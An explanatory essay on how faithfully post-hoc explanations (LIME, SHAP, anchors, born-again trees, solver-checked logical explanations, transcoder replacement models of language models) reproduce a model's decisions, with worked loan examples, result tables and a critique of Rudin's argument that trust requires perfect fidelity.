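Dividing by 4 makes a wrong class count as 1 when the classes are +1 and −1. An applicant would care about the relevance error, which measures how much the model's output varies among people whom the explanation does not distinguish from the applicant. For neural networks, finding the explanation with the smallest relevance error is computationally intractable. The fidelity error is much easier to estimate because it only requires sampling cases and querying the model.

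Koriche and colleagues prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error,

where σ determines how tightly the sampled cases cluster around x. Each condition flips independently, with a probability of 27% when σ is 1 and 12% when σ is 2.

The proof uses only the cases that the explanation does not distinguish from x. For these cases, the weighted sum equals f(x), so the two errors measure the same thing. The contribution of these cases to the fidelity error is at most the total fidelity error. The relevance error is that contribution divided by the probability of drawing such a case. This probability is at least the chance that none of the k named conditions flips, which is 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k.

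With five conditions, the factor is 4.8 when σ is 1, 1.9 when σ is 2, and 1.3 when σ is 3. If σ is 1, a fidelity error of 0.05 therefore allows up to 24% of apparently identical applicants to get a different decision. Each additional condition usually improves the fit but loosens the guarantee, by a factor of 1.37 when σ is 1. In tests on four datasets, the better fit outweighed the looser guarantee, and the relevance error fell steadily as the number of conditions, k, rose from 1 to 8.

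The guarantee does not hold in reverse, because an explanation can be right about everyone it describes and still have a large fidelity error if it is wrong about other people. For yes-or-no decisions, the fidelity error cannot reach zero unless the decision depends on a single condition, because a weighted sum of several conditions takes more than two values.

Koriche and colleagues compared their method with LIME on neural networks trained on 16 datasets, using five features and a σ of 1. The table shows four of the datasets. Lower values are better throughout.

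| Dataset | Fidelity error, new method | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, new method | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| Adult | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |

LIME often had the lower fidelity error, but its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. This is because LIME doesn't have to reproduce the model's output for the explained case, and it failed to do so in all 160 tests. This lets it fit the neighbourhood better on average, but the guarantee no longer applies. On one dataset, LIME's relevance error was 5.2 times its fidelity error, above the limit of 4.8. Each dataset had only ten test cases, with widely varying errors, so the consistent pattern across datasets is better evidence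 than any single dataset's result.

### Replacement models for language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Its layers contain attention blocks, which move information between positions in the text, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position separately. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic built a more readable substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, 2025). It has a large dictionary of features, many of which stand for something a person can name, such as Copenhagen. Only a few features are active at any position, and each can contribute to the output of its own layer and all later ones.

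The training objective is again a measure of disagreement plus a penalty. The disagreement is the squared difference between the transcoder's outputs and the MLPs' outputs, and the penalty grows as the features become more active. Substituting the trained transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model, whose predictions one can compare with the original model's.

Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of 300,000 to 10 million features for a small model with 18 layers. Larger dictionaries matched the model's predictions more often. The largest predicted the same next token as the model for 50% of test prompts. On average, only 88 of its 10 million features were active per token, and its outputs had an error of about 11.5% relative to the MLPs' outputs. Errors in early layers distort the inputs to later ones, which is one reason why half of the predictions differed.

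The 50% score depends on the prompts, which were limited to those the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so that easy predictions would not inflate the score. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched 98.7% of the model's predictions, but on prompts from that study's own tasks, so comparing the two scores reveals little about which replacement is better. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still gives about 50% for full replacement.

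Dictionary size and the number of active features are two different kinds of complexity. As the dictionaries for the 18-layer model grew, the error fell while the number of active features stayed roughly the same. Having more features to choose from made the description more accurate without making it longer, much as allowing a comparison between savings and debt shortened the explanation of the loan model. The drawback is that someone has to work out what millions of features mean.

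Distributing a fixed number of active features differently across layers can also make an explanation more faithful. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, and allowed 360 active features per token. With ten features in each layer, 27.6% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs remained unexplained. Letting the transcoder distribute the 360 freely reduced this to 27.1%. It assigned 12 to 14 features to most of the middle layers, which were the hardest to reproduce, and fewer than one to the last. The overall gain was small, and the transcoder reproduced the last nine layers less well than before. Zhuo and colleagues also found that the error falls in a regular way as the dictionary or the number of active features grows.

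To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each MLP's output back in and keep the attention patterns fixed. This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so its fidelity there is 1.0. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the match is exact only because "error nodes" contain whatever the features fail to capture. Nobody knows what the error nodes mean, and removing them severely disrupts the model.

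The resulting graph of features and their influence on one another is usually too big to read, so the researchers delete the less influential nodes. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the most important nodes comes from the remaining features, rather than from errors or deleted nodes. The table shows four versions of the graph for one prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym.

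| Nodes in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers use the 55-node version by default. Going from 27 to 55 nodes adds 0.12 to completeness, while going from 137 to 236 adds only 0.04, so here too the later gains require the most additional nodes.

A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily make the replacement model respond to changes as the original does. Ameisen and colleagues altered features in the local replacement model and made the same changes in the original. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over subsequent layers, with signs that the divergence was slightly worse for larger dictionaries.

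It's unclear whether such dictionaries are the best way to express these explanations. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did much better than the model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, another common kind of feature dictionary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) keeps only the most active neurons in each MLP, in some versions with a simple learned correction. Transcoders reproduced the MLPs' outputs about as well as some of these versions, but substituting them for the MLPs changed the model's predictions substantially more than substituting any neuron version did. Part of the mismatch may therefore come from the choice of features rather than from a limit on how simply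 anyone can describe the model.

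## Explanations that match the model exactly

Some explanations have a fidelity of exactly 1.0 by construction, so nobody has to estimate the score from a sample. Depending on the explanation, the match holds only at the explained input, throughout a region, or for every possible input.

An explanation can easily match the model at one input. SHAP's attributions always do, but so would any other way of dividing the same total between savings and debt. LIME doesn't guarantee even this match. Koriche and colleagues report in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) that the average gap between LIME's explanation and the model at the explained input ranged from 0.03 for data on medical charges to 0.78 for the Nomao data.

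### Every possible input

A model that people can read, such as a short decision tree, is its own explanation, with a fidelity of 1.0 everywhere. The drawback is that the bank has to choose such a model even if a more complicated one would predict better.

Each tree in a random forest is readable, but the forest decides by majority vote, and few people can follow ten trees at once. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) describes a method for converting a forest into the smallest single tree that makes the same decision for every possible input.

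Suppose a bank uses a forest of three trees, each of which tests one condition. The first votes to approve if savings exceed 0.5, the second if savings exceed 0.8, and the third if debt is below 0.5. These cut-offs divide the square of applicants into six cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same votes.

| | Savings up to 0.5 | Savings 0.5 to 0.8 | Savings above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt below 0.5 | refuse (1 vote of 3) | approve (2 of 3) | approve (3 of 3) |
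| Debt 0.5 or more | refuse (0 of 3) | refuse (1 of 3) | approve (2 of 3) |

Vidal and colleagues search for the best tree with dynamic programming, which solves each subproblem once and stores the answer. A region whose cells all get the same decision needs no further questions, so its depth is 0. For any other region,

depth = 1 + min over cuts of max(depth of one side, depth of the other side).

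In the example, cutting first at a debt of 0.5 separates the two rows, and each row needs one more question, so the tree has a depth of 2 and four leaves. Cutting first at savings of 0.5 leaves a block of four cells that needs two more questions, so that tree would have a depth of 3.

A cruder conversion, described in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024), always works but can produce an enormous tree. It puts a copy of the second tree at every leaf of the first, a copy of the third at every leaf of the result, and so on. Ten trees with eight leaves each could give 8¹⁰ leaves, over a billion. Vidal and colleagues' method produced far smaller trees from forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each. The table gives averages over ten forests per dataset.

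| Dataset | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the smallest exact tree | Leaves after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 36 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 47 | 37 | 31 |
| FICO (credit) | 47 | 39 | 16 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 43 | 12 | 13 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 215 | 22 |

On three datasets, the exact tree was smaller than the forest it replaced. On the breast cancer data, the tree was much too large to read, so it wasn't an understandable explanation despite its perfect fidelity.

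The last column is for trees that Vidal and colleagues pruned, which gives up the guarantee of an exact match. They pruned trees built for minimum depth, so one pruned tree is larger than the smallest exact one. An exact tree has to copy the forest even where there are no training cases, including impossible combinations such as a pregnant man. Pruning removes every question that has training cases on only one side. This hardly affected accuracy, but on the breast cancer data it fell from 95.3% to 94.6%, so the pruned trees must have disagreed with the forests on at least 0.7% of those test cases.

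Finding the smallest exact tree is NP-hard, so all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. Even checking that a given tree matches a forest everywhere is NP-hard. Minimising the number of leaves took 23 minutes on average for the breast cancer forests. A faster version took about a second and was still exact, but its trees had 48% more leaves. These forests were also small compared with Ribeiro and colleagues' loan model, which combined 400 trees.

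A born-again tree reproduces the forest's decisions but not its vote counts. The tree in the example answers "approve" for applicants with low debt whether the vote was two to one or unanimous. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that also preserves the probabilities. It replaces each tree in an ensemble with the smallest tree that gives the same prediction for any possible input, and leaves the voting unchanged. For many shallow ensembles trained with AdaBoost, which weights the trees' votes, this removed more than 15% of the leaves, but the reader still has to add up the votes of many trees.

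### One region

A large neural network is unlikely to have a short exact description over all inputs, but a ReLU network, like those in Sun and colleagues' tests, has an exact linear formula within each region, a set of inputs for which the same units are on. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) defines a ReLU unit as one that outputs max(0, x). The unit is on when x is positive, passing x on unchanged, and off when x is negative.

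Suppose a bank's network has two such units and approves applicants with a score above 0:

score = max(0, s − 0.2) − 2 · max(0, d − 0.4) − 0.1.

The two units divide the applicants into four regions.

| Savings unit | Debt unit | Region | Exact score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | savings above 0.2, debt above 0.4 | s − 2d + 0.5 | approve if s > 2d − 0.5 |
| on | off | savings above 0.2, debt up to 0.4 | s − 0.3 | approve if s > 0.3 |
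| off | on | savings up to 0.2, debt above 0.4 | 0.7 − 2d | refuse |
| off | off | savings up to 0.2, debt up to 0.4 | −0.1 | refuse |

The same calculation works for larger networks. With one layer of units, the score is a · max(0, Wx + b) + c, where the matrix W and the lists a and b hold the network's weights. Let M be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Within the region, the score is a · M(Wx + b) + c, so the coefficients of the exact linear formula are aMW. Deeper networks require one such matrix per layer. Someone with access to the weights can therefore get the formula for any applicant with very little computation.

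The formula can mislead anyone who doesn't know the region where it applies. For the applicant with savings of 0.4 and debt of 0.6, the first row of the table correctly implies that the bank would approve the loan if debt fell below 0.45. For an applicant with savings of 0.1 and debt of 0.6, the formula is 0.7 − 2d, which turns positive once debt falls below 0.35. But the formula stops applying when debt falls to 0.4, and the network refuses everyone with savings of 0.1, whatever their debt. The explanation therefore wrongly implies that this applicant could get the loan by reducing debt, even though its fidelity is 1.0 throughout its region.

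Together, the formulas for all the regions would explain the whole network exactly. But n units can form up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and even Sun and colleagues' small credit networks could have hundreds of regions.

### A list of altered inputs

If a model has finitely many possible inputs, a list of its output for each one explains it exactly. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) applies this idea to image classifiers. It divides a picture into d segments, each either visible or blacked out, so the picture has 2^d versions. A surrogate tree with one leaf for each version, containing the model's output for that version, has perfect fidelity on all of them. Ten segments require 1,024 leaves, and twenty require over a million.

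Such a tree is a lookup table, but it can still yield short explanations. For a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, divided into eight segments, Sokol and Flach searched the complete tree and found that as few as two segments were enough to keep the classification "tennis ball". But the rule that gave the highest probability of "Labrador retriever" specified all eight.

Sokol and Flach also offer a weaker guarantee for smaller trees. They set each leaf's value to the model's output for the version of the picture with the fewest hidden segments among those that reach the leaf. A tree with four leaves is then guaranteed to match the model on 4 of the 256 versions. It may differ on the rest, so they suggest testing other what-if questions on the model itself.

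Even the complete tree covers only versions of one photograph made with one filler colour. Sokol and Flach hid all but one segment of a husky photograph. The model gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77% when the hidden segments were filled with their average colours, and 9% when they were black. Two complete trees, one for each filler, would both have a fidelity of 1.0 but give different answers. The guarantee also fails for numbers sorted into ranges. A leaf for "savings between 0.25 and 0.5" covers many applicants, and the model may not treat them all alike.

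### Rules that guarantee one decision

To explain a single decision, a rule only has to be right about the cases it covers. For the precision of an anchor R that explains the decision on x, Günther and colleagues give the formula

precision = P(R holds and the decision is the same as for x) / P(R holds),

where P is the distribution of inputs. They call an anchor perfect if its precision is 1. For the original loan model, "debt is at least 0.6 and savings are at most 0.4" is a perfect anchor that covers 16% of applicants.

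Whether a rule is perfect depends on P. If every applicant's savings and debt added up to 1, "debt is at least 0.6" would be perfect on its own, because everyone it covered would have savings of at most 0.4. An outsider can only estimate a rule's precision. If 1,000 random applicants who satisfy a rule all get the same decision, we can be 95% confident that the rule fails in fewer than about 0.3% of cases, but we can't conclude that it never fails.

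A logical explanation doesn't depend on a distribution. It is a set S of features whose values fix the decision whatever the other features are:

f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ that has the same values as x on S.

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proposed computing such sets with automated reasoning. The set of all features always qualifies, so the aim is to find a small one. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls a set minimal if dropping any feature would break the guarantee, and minimum if no other qualifying set has fewer features.

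Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor or who has both a steady job and a clean payment record. An applicant with all three gets the loan. The guarantor alone ensures approval, so {guarantor} is a minimum explanation. The set {job, record} also ensures approval, and neither feature would do so alone, so this set is minimal. It is not minimum because {guarantor} is smaller.

A simple procedure finds a minimal set by trying to drop one feature at a time. If it starts with the job, it drops the job because the record and the guarantor still ensure approval. It then drops the record because the guarantor alone is enough, and it has to keep the guarantor. If it starts with the guarantor instead, it ends with the job and the record. The explanation an applicant receives can therefore depend on the order in which the software tries the features.

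Logical explanations can be shorter than the path through an exact tree. An applicant to the bank that uses the forest has savings of 0.9 and debt of 0.3. The born-again tree approves this applicant because debt is below 0.5 and savings are above 0.5, but savings of 0.9 are enough for approval at any level of debt, so the logical explanation can leave out debt.

These explanations can also be useless. On the original loan model, the applicant with savings of 0.4 and debt of 0.6 would get the loan if either figure changed enough, so the only logical explanation has to include both. That explanation guarantees only that the bank would refuse an identical application.

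### Checking a rule with a solver

A solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, or proves that none exist. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), by the same three researchers who proposed the logical approach, uses a solver to check explanations of boosted trees, which add up scores from many small trees. The check has three steps.

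1. Translate the model into conditions. Each path through a tree becomes a statement such as "if the animal has a tail, this tree contributes −0.0547".
2. Add the feature values that the explanation names, and the condition that the model makes a different decision.
3. Run the solver. If it proves that no input meets all the conditions, the explanation is guaranteed. Otherwise, it returns a counterexample.

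In one example, a model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor explained this by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the same dataset has none of these either, but the model classified it as an amphibian. The corrected explanation had six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs, and a tail.

The check needs access to the model's internals, which an outsider who can only submit applications doesn't have. It is also computationally hard. With twenty yes-or-no features left free, a rule covers about a million inputs, and the number doubles with each further feature. Solvers can often rule out large groups of inputs at once, but their worst-case time is exponential. Finding a minimal explanation, one from which no feature can be dropped, takes one such check per feature. A minimum explanation, which has the fewest features possible, is believed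 to be harder to find because the solver has to search through sets of features as well as inputs. On German credit data, repairing a faulty explanation took 8 seconds on average, while finding the smallest correct one took 63.

### How often heuristic explanations fail

Ignatiev and colleagues checked LIME's and Anchor's explanations for every distinct case in five datasets. The models had 50 trees per class. An explanation failed if the solver found one possible input that fitted it but for which the model made a different decision. The last two columns show the average number of conditions in Anchor's rules before and after the solver corrected them.

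| Dataset | LIME failed | Anchor failed | Conditions in Anchor's rule | Conditions after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending Club | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Anchor's rules were mostly too short to guarantee the model's prediction, except on the Lending Club data, where one or two conditions usually sufficed. LIME doesn't produce rules, so the researchers treated its top features as a rule and set the number of features in advance to match what a correct explanation needed.

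This test is so strict that a single counterexample fails a rule that is right in 99.9% of cases, well above Anchor's usual target. The counterexample may even describe a person who could not exist. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) also found that LIME, SHAP and Anchor were seldom correct by this standard, but known regularities in the data ruled out some of the counterexamples. The failure rates therefore show how rarely these explanations hold without exception, not how often they would mislead an applicant. Counting the counterexamples would come closer to measuring that, and *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* proposes a way to do so for Anchor.

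### How large a network solvers can handle

For neural networks, researchers usually weaken the guarantee so that it holds only when the features outside the explanation stay within a small distance ε of their original values. De Palma and colleagues computed explanations of this kind for networks that recognise handwritten digits in 784-pixel images, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| ReLU units | ε | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
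|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The results for the two larger networks are averages over only ten and three images. For the largest, the explanation covers more than half the image, and the solver ran out of time on 249 of the explanation's 457 pixels. Keeping those pixels fixed preserves the guarantee, but some of them may be unnecessary. De Palma and colleagues made these results possible by allowing undecided pixels in the definition of an explanation. Under the standard definition, computing explanations for the same network took about four hours per image, and the solver could not show that any pixel was needed.

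One obstacle is the number of checks. According to *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025), an earlier method called VeriX makes one solver query per feature, so a one-megapixel photograph would need a million queries. Testing each pixel separately and then discarding all that seem irrelevant can discard too much. In the guarantor example, the applicant would still get the loan if either the job or the guarantor were removed, but not if both were.

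Boumazouza and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating an upper limit on how far each pixel could push the network towards another class. If the limits for a group of pixels add up to too little to change the decision, they can discard the whole group. On a small convolutional network for digits, with an ε of 0.05, their full method's explanations averaged 114 pixels and took 34 seconds, compared with 160 pixels and 57 seconds for an improved version of VeriX. They also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, on small colour photographs. Because the limits can overestimate a pixel's effect, the explanation may include unnecessary pixels unless an exact solver makes a final pass.

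The largest network De Palma and colleagues tested had 17 million parameters, while the language model Zhuo and colleagues studied has about 8 billion. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) simplifies the network before checking it but still depends on the same kind of solver, and it acknowledges that such solvers remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

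## The argument that trust needs perfect fidelity

Exact methods work only for small models, single regions and single decisions, so most people who receive an explanation of a large model get one that may disagree with the model on some inputs. Rudin argues that neither such an explanation nor the model it explains deserves trust. Whether that is right depends on what makes trust deserved.

### Warranted trust

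*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in terms of contracts. A contract is something specific that people expect of a model, such as predicting repayment correctly or not discriminating by race. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the model if they believe it can keep the contract and accept the risk of being wrong. Someone with nothing at stake may have an opinion about the model but doesn't trust it in this sense.

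Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. If making the model worse at its job would lower a person's trust, that trust was warranted. A loan officer who trusts a credit model because its screens look professional would still trust it after its predictions deteriorated, so the officer's trust is unwarranted, even if the model happens to be excellent. Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing this experimentally by measuring people's trust, handicapping or improving the model, and measuring their trust again.

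The definition can be extended to explanations, where the contract is that the model behaves as the explanation describes. An applicant who believes "approve if savings exceed 0.5" because it sounds sensible would believe it just as firmly if it matched only half of the bank's decisions. Warranted trust in an explanation has to depend on fidelity in some way, and Rudin thinks the fidelity must be perfect.

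### Rudin's argument

The argument takes up only two paragraphs of Rudin's paper. It has five steps:

1. An explanation that is simpler than the model differs from it for some inputs.
2. Where they differ, the explanation is wrong. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time.
3. The reader cannot tell which cases it gets wrong.
4. So the reader cannot trust the explanation.
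5. So the reader cannot trust the model either.

The third step is mostly implicit. Rudin complains that we cannot "know for certain whether our explanation is correct", which would matter much less if the errors were easy to spot.

### Whether a simpler explanation must be wrong

Rudin supports the first step by arguing that an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the model, so nobody would need the model any more. Born-again trees seem to be a counterexample, since they reproduce a forest's decisions for every possible input. Rudin anticipates this objection and replies that the original model would then count as interpretable. The reply is good in practice, because if a tree with 12 leaves makes the same decisions as a forest, the bank can publish the tree and stop using the forest. But it also makes the first step true almost by definition, because any model with a short exact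 explanation no longer counts as a black box.

Explanations that cover only some inputs are a harder case for Rudin's argument. The rule "debt is at least 0.6 and savings are at most 0.4" is right about every applicant it covers and makes no prediction about the rest. It is never wrong, even though it is simpler than the bank's model and cannot replace it. Rudin defines an explanation as a model that replicates most of the black box's behaviour, which excludes a rule that covers only 16% of applicants. However, a refused applicant might receive exactly this kind of rule as an explanation.

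Rudin would probably answer that such a rule leaves out too much. She argues in the same paper that explanations often omit so much detail that they make no sense. For example, a heat map can show which part of a photograph an image classifier relied on without showing what the classifier did with it. This is a fair criticism of many explanations, but the argument depends on the explanation being wrong, not just incomplete.

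Rudin's second step, from 90% agreement to a tenth of the explanations being incorrect, also depends on the kind of surrogate. A global surrogate with 90% fidelity does give the wrong answer for a tenth of cases. But if each applicant gets a separate local surrogate that agrees with the model on 90% of nearby cases, every surrogate could be right about the applicant it was made for.

The error rate can also be higher than 10% among the people who most want an explanation, since a surrogate that approves everyone can score well and still be wrong about every refusal. An explanation can match the model's decision while citing features the model never used. Rudin thinks this happened in a well-known analysis of the reoffending score COMPAS.

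### Whether a reader can find the errors

Some errors are easy to find. If the bank refuses an applicant with savings of 0.6 and debt of 0.8, the applicant can see that the explanation "approve if savings exceed 0.5" doesn't match the decision. Anyone who knows the decision and can apply the explanation to their own figures can make this check, so the third step is false for their own case.

However, people usually want to apply an explanation beyond their own case. They might ask whether paying off some debt would help, or whether the bank treats similar applicants the same way. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study how much data it takes to check whether explanations hold beyond a single case. Their auditor, who might be a regulator or a group of applicants pooling their letters, has the model's decision and explanation for each person in a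 random sample, but cannot submit invented cases.

In this framework, a local explanation consists of a region around a person and a simple classifier for that region. Its local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the classifier and the model disagree. The auditor chooses how much local loss is acceptable, then estimates how many of the explanations exceed that limit. A region that contains only one person always has a local loss of 0, but then the explanation adds nothing to the decision.

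However, the auditor needs to see other people in each region. Suppose each explanation covers everyone within 0.1 of the applicant on every feature. If there are two features and applicants are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on each, such a region holds 4% of applicants, or about 40 people in a sample of 1,000. With ten features, it holds about one applicant in ten million.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of people an auditor needs is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people in the smallest region. With fewer, every auditing method has at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong estimate for some model and some set of explanations. This is true even when each explanation is just a box with a single predicted class. They also describe a method that works with roughly the required number of people. It splits them into two groups and tests the explanations given to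 one group on the other.

Larger regions do not always avoid the problem, because they can be impossible to describe accurately. In one of their examples, the data lie on three closely spaced concentric spheres, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. Any linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere that covers a ball around that point either is wrong about at least a sixth of the cases in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit is less than one case in a billion.

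These results depend heavily on what the auditor is allowed to do. An auditor who can submit invented applicants can generate them inside the region. If the auditor can make them realistic, about 740 queries are enough to estimate one explanation's local loss to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise conclude that checking explanations requires a third party with more access to the model. They also think rules like anchors can be checked from decisions alone when the data have few features.

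So whether the third step is true depends on the reader. It is close to true for an applicant with a letter from the bank, and mostly false for a regulator who can query the model. Rudin could still object that a sample never gives certainty, and that somebody has to troubleshoot two models instead of one. The second objection seems stronger to me, because people rarely demand certainty before they trust anything else.

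### Explanations as idealised models

Critics have called post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" that yields only "ersatz" understanding. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) accepts that explanations are simpler than the model and sometimes disagree with it, but denies that this makes them useless, arguing that science relies on false models all the time. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) also tries to answer the critics' charge.

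One of Fleisher's examples is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its temperature and the amount of gas. It assumes that molecules don't attract one another and take up almost no space. Both assumptions are false, and the van der Waals equation, which corrects for them, is more accurate. Yet students who learn the simpler law still come to understand something about gases. Another example is a model of why vampire bats share food with bats that failed to feed. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Neither is true of bats, but the model shows how returning favours can pay off in the long run.

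Fleisher thinks such falsehoods help in three ways, and that LIME's falsehoods help in the same ways. They make a model simple enough to follow, as when LIME replaces a neural network with a short sum. They show which factors hardly matter by setting their effects to zero, as when LIME drops a feature. And they isolate one pattern from many others, as when LIME considers only small changes to an applicant's figures. An explanation can therefore provide significant understanding without perfect fidelity.

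The comparison with the gas law is a persuasive reply to the claim that no inaccurate explanation can be useful, but a weaker defence of trusting a particular explanation. Fleisher notes that the limits within which the gas law works are well understood. A physicist knows when not to rely on it, whereas an applicant doesn't know where LIME's surrogate fails. Flagging can also mislead. The loan surrogate fitted on debt alone omits savings only because its length is limited, but a reader would naturally conclude that savings don't matter.

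Fleisher claims only that post-hoc explanation can work in principle, and admits that many current explanations may not be well supported, since LIME and SHAP can disagree about which features mattered and attackers can manipulate some methods. Rudin doesn't deny that approximations can be informative, but she would call them "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Their positions are therefore closer than they first appear. A developer can learn a lot from a trend with known exceptions, but a refused applicant needs to know whether they are one of the exceptions.

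### Whether distrust carries over to the model

The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a bad explanation doesn't make a good model worse. Someone who explains the bank's model with the savings rule will be wrong about a quarter of its decisions, but that doesn't change how many borrowers repay.

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. People gain intrinsic trust when they understand how a model reasons and find the reasoning acceptable, as when a doctor cites respectable studies. They gain extrinsic trust from the model's results, as when a doctor has a long record of correct diagnoses. An unfaithful explanation undermines intrinsic trust but not extrinsic trust. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, agree that a good enough record can justify believing a model's predictions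 without an account of why they are right.

But a track record supports trust only if the test cases resemble the cases the model will face, circumstances do not change much afterwards, and the score measures what people are trusting the model to do. If a bank tests its model on borrowers from a boom, the score may be misleading in a recession. A model that is 95% accurate overall could be much less accurate for some group of applicants.

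Explanations can help with that last problem. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a classifier that is right only half the time, no better than chance. An explanation shows that it is much more reliable for some kinds of people than for others. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but users can now trust it for the people it classifies well. This only works if the explanation identifies those people correctly, so fidelity still matters.

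Rudin could also reply that good test results don't guarantee good decisions in use. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Staff are unlikely to notice an error's effect on the score when nobody can follow how the score is calculated.

Rudin's broader case doesn't depend on the fifth step. She argues that readable models are often about as accurate as black boxes when the data consist of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other, while being able to interpret the results led to bigger improvements, including corrections to the data. If that holds for loans, a bank has little reason to use a black box, whether or not people could justifiably trust it. Her case is much weaker for images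 and translation, because Fleisher points out that many developers find neural networks have a significant advantage there.

### Informative explanations

Günther and colleagues, in a paper revised in November 2026, offer what looks like the best mathematical support for treating perfect fidelity as special. They ask what a reader can rule out after receiving an explanation. The definition uses three sets of functions:

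- F contains every function that the reader thinks the model could be.
- F_predict contains the functions in F that give the same output as the model for the explained input.
- F_explain contains the functions in F_predict for which the explanation would also be correct.

An explanation is non-trivial if F_explain is smaller than F_predict, which lets the reader rule out at least one function. To be informative, it must rule out some pattern of predictions. More exactly, a random sample of inputs must, with positive probability, have at least one pattern of outputs that some function in F_predict produces but no function in F_explain does.

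The stricter definition covers cases like the slope of a decision tree. A tree's output is constant within each leaf, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the cuts. Learning that the slope is zero for an applicant rules out trees with a cut exactly at that applicant's figures. But for any such tree, another tree with the cut moved slightly makes the same predictions on the sample, so the slope is non-trivial but not informative.

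Perfect fidelity alone doesn't make an explanation informative. Günther and colleagues give the example of an explanation that repeats the model's output, as if the bank wrote "we refused your application because our decision was to refuse it". This is perfectly faithful because F_explain is the same as F_predict, but the reader learns nothing from it.

How much an explanation reveals also depends on what the reader already knows about the model. Suppose the applicant whose probability of repayment is 0.4 learns that it rises by 0.5 per unit of savings and falls by 0.5 per unit of debt. If they know the model is linear, they can work out the whole formula. But if the model could be any differentiable function, they can't rule out any pattern of predictions for other applicants, because the slope could change as soon as savings or debt does.

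The main results below cover several kinds of explanation and assume that inputs have a positive density, which means roughly that no region of possible inputs has zero probability.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the input | any differentiable function | a function with bounded slopes that change at a limited rate |
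| SHAP | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | no case given | a tree, even of unlimited depth |
| Some counterfactual | a tree of any depth or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | no case given | a tree of any depth or any continuous function |

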